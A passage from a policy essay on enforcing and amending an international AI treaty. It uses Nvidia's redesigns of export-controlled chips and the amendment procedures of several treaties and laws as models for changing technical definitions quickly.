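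But a panel can't judge training logs that a government refuses to show it. Members nominated by governments might also defend anything those governments did, which would create the veto that worried Tax Research UK. Choosing members from countries without large AI projects and letting a majority decide would reduce that problem, though the panel would have less expertise.

An AI treaty would still have no equivalent of a tax authority. The principal purpose test is in tax treaties, but national officials apply it and national courts hear the appeals. An AI treaty could similarly require each member to pass an anti-avoidance law for its own developers, as the EU directive does for corporate tax. Courts in different countries would then apply the rule differently, as courts within the United States already do.

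That approach could work against Northgate's affiliates. It would be much less effective against a government's own laboratory, because that government would decide whether to investigate. For government laboratories, the treaty could let other members demand extra inspections once the panel had found against an arrangement, but not authorise sanctions or force. A government willing to refuse inspectors could still keep the merged model.

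## Amending technical definitions quickly

A regulator that can rewrite a definition can cover a scheme from then on without persuading a court that the scheme abused the old definition. It usually can't undo what has already happened. Many agreements therefore include a technical amendment procedure, which allows changes to definitions, lists or thresholds without renegotiating the whole agreement. American controls on AI chips give some idea of how fast such a procedure has to be, because the dates of the rule changes and of the responses to them are known.

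### Nvidia's redesigned chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exporters would need a licence to sell China any chip that reached both of these limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, based on the chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works on. The second was a rate of data exchange with other chips, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second. A designer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by keeping a chip below either limit.

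Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month after the announcement, Chinese server makers were advertising the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The BIS rule already covered chips that a user could program to reach 600. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to reach that speed and that the chip met the government's "clear test", Euronews (2022) reported.

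On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the transfer limit from its test because it thought the redesigned chips were nearly as good for training AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If BIS had instead lowered the limit to 400, Nvidia could have sold a chip that ran at 399. Data-centre chips now needed a licence if they scored at least 4,800, or if they scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" of at least 5.92. BIS added the density measure, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one, Export Compliance Daily reported. For some weaker chips, exporters to China had to give BIS 25 days' notice, during which it could object.

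Nvidia had samples of three new chips within 23 days, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). The most important, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9. The notice requirement started at a score of 2,400 for chips of that density, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with that score, so the H20 was just below both thresholds.

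In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, according to Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements for NVIDIA H20 Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* reports that Nvidia then planned to release a version with less memory by July.

| Gap | First reported | Government response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
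| Slower data transfer (A800) | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| Lower score and density (H20) | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months |
| Renting chips abroad | Known by 2023 | November 2026 | About 3 years |

CSET had expected BIS to deal with rented chips within about a year of the 2023 rule. The delays mattered because a new rule does not recall chips customers already have. The October 2023 rule also restricted the H800, another of Nvidia's reduced-performance chips, but DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that alarmed American investors in early 2025, Quartz reports.

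The A800 is a clearer case of circumvention than the H20. BIS wanted to limit the training of advanced models, and the A800 kept all of the A100's calculating speed. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's, which is roughly the kind of reduction a limit on training chips is meant to produce. But it was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. That became more important as developers made models reason for longer before answering, so by 2025 the 2023 test measured only part of what made a chip valuable.

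The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed both rules before inviting public comments. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS answers companies that had asked for more consultation and time to prepare, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. That is a good reason to act without warning, but the speed caused problems for companies. One commenter complained that BIS had not seemed ready to explain its own rule.

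### Fast powers that loosen a rule

The US government could relax the controls just as quickly. It let H20 sales resume in July 2025, three months after restricting them, according to Wu, a researcher at the think tank ECIPE. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, JD Supra reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, has officials consider applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The score threshold is more than four times the 2022 limit. BIS used its power to change the rules without prior notice and comment, as it had when tightening them.

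The new policy requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and it limits exports of a product to China to half of its American sales. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, and case-by-case review offers little protection if the official in charge wants a particular outcome.

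Frequent changes also make it harder to know what the law is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its 50% ownership rule six weeks after publishing it. Guidance from BIS (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing part of a separate rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, and a company that reads only the regulation would not know about that policy.

In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again with the remote access rule, which gave companies with sales under way 90 days to get licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

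### Changing a list by treaty

BIS can act quickly because it does not need another government's consent. Treaties and other laws speed up technical changes in several ways.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time | Does it bind those who object? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, simplified procedure | Members, by not objecting; otherwise their conference | About 20 months for Novichoks | Yes | The lists of chemicals and technical details |
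| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Two-thirds of members voting, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | About a year | Yes | Amounts and dates for chemicals already covered |
| US temporary drug scheduling | The Attorney General | 30 days' notice | Yes | Adds a drug for two years, or three with an extension |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | All 42 members | Usually yearly | Any member can block a change | Lists of goods that members agree to control |
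| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | Yes | The compute threshold and related criteria |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The director-general, then the Executive Council | Immediate | For thirty days | Compute limits, cluster sizes and the scope of restricted research |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals is approved if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides, and can do so by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus.

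After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents. Russia made a rival proposal. In November 2019 the conference adopted revised versions of both, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, so using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal. If the ban covered only listed chemicals, twenty months would be dangerously slow. The lists mainly determine what members must declare and open to inspectors. An AI treaty could work similarly, with a broad ban in the main text and a list of monitored techniques in an annex. The ban would then cover a new method while members argued about how to monitor it.

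Members of the **Montreal Protocol** on the ozone layer can vote by majority to change the phase-out schedule for a chemical it already covers. The change also binds members that voted against it, because they accepted this procedure when they joined. In September 2007, members brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, and the new dates took effect the following May. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add another group, HFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. Governments seem readier to accept a majority vote on how fast to phase out a chemical than on which chemicals to restrict.

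The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its decisions require consensus, which became much harder to reach after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other members began to adopt controls separately. In September 2024 the United States restricted quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. The waiver encouraged governments to adopt similar rules, and Russia had no vote on them. But separate controls also left exporters with several national lists to follow, and a buyer could look for a supplier in a country that had not yet acted.

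### Temporary bans on new drugs

Illegal drug makers face a similar incentive to Nvidia's designers. If the law bans a molecule by name, a chemist can alter one part of it and sell a substance that the ban does not cover. American law lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The statute bars direct court review of the order, but in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court accepted that defendants could challenge the order when prosecuted under it.

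In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, so chemists could no longer escape the ban by slightly changing a molecule. But the class included substances nobody had tested, some of which might be harmless or medically useful. The order was due to expire in February 2020, so elected legislators had to vote to keep the ban. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in July 2025.

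### The EU's two procedures

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that the legislature has authorised it to make. It must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can then reject the change but not rewrite it. They have three months to do so, and either can extend this by another three.

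The Commission can also add to the benchmarks and indicators it uses to identify powerful models. This is useful because a regulator may need to change what it measures as well as the threshold number, as BIS did in 2023. But the Commission can also use its power to loosen the rules. If it followed Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, many models would no longer trigger the presumption.

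The Commission cannot add to the list of prohibited practices this way. It must review the list each year, but only Parliament and the Council can change it, through new legislation. They added the ban on "nudification" apps to a bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 for other purposes. The law took effect in July 2026 and the ban in December, just over a year after the proposal.

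That was quick for EU legislation, partly because the bill was already under way. The same law also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A year is still a long time for the victims of a new kind of abuse. But bans determine what people may do at all, often under threat of heavy fines, so it is reasonable to require elected representatives to vote on them. The EU could shorten the wait by letting the Commission impose temporary bans that expire unless Parliament and the Council confirm them.

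### The thirty-day power in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement has the fastest of these treaty procedures. If waiting would pose a security risk, its director-general can immediately change the limits on training compute, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the scope of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

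The draft leaves three problems.

The fast power does not cover the definition of a training run. If a laboratory got round that definition by using an external memory instead of adjusting the model's parameters, the director-general could restrict research into the method but could not immediately count its use as training. The chip controls suggest this is a serious omission, because a designer who can avoid what a rule measures does not need to worry about its numerical limit.

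It is also unclear whether a change would last thirty days. Scher and colleagues give each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, without saying that it is suspended in an emergency. A government whose laboratory had caused the alarm could argue that it may veto the change on the first day. If it may not, it can still block the change's approval and let the laboratory resume work on day thirty-one. The draft does not say whether the director-general could then impose the same change again.

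Finally, the director-general could use the power to loosen a limit. This is difficult because the power requires a security risk, but a government could claim that its defensive AI project needed more compute. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It also lets the treaty's staff change the definition of restricted research when researchers or organisations request it. Some of those requests would be sensible, but the people making them will mostly want fewer restrictions.

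### Safeguards for an emergency power

A treaty should let its authority tighten a rule immediately but require a slower, public procedure to loosen one. Under this arrangement, BIS could have restricted the A800 overnight but would have had to invite comments before changing its policy on the H200. An authority acting quickly will sometimes restrict harmless work, but it can correct this by exempting particular projects, as MIRI's draft allows for medical technology and self-driving cars.

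Advance notice would defeat the purpose of an emergency change. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would need about seven hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could finish a run before a lower limit took effect. A developer already partway through a lawful run should have to save the model and pause, but should not face a penalty for work done before the change. It would have to pay for idle chips during the pause, but would keep its training progress.

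An emergency change should probably last longer than thirty days. The Montreal Protocol bases its adjustments on assessments by expert panels, and an AI panel would need time to examine a new training method and hear from the developer. Six months would give the panel that time and still prevent one official from making permanent law. The panel should publish its findings before the council votes, so that any government that vetoes the change has to respond to them.

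The hardest question to settle is whether the United States and China should have a veto. They might refuse to join without one, but either could use it to protect its own developers from any lasting change. One solution is to reverse the default, as the World Trade Organization does with dispute rulings, which take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. An emergency limit would then stay in force unless both governments voted against it.

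They would be more likely to accept this if the treaty set a floor for the limit, for example a tenth of the original. Any further cut would need the consent of both governments. A tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress in training methods at the slowest rate Barnett cites, but only about seven months at the fastest.
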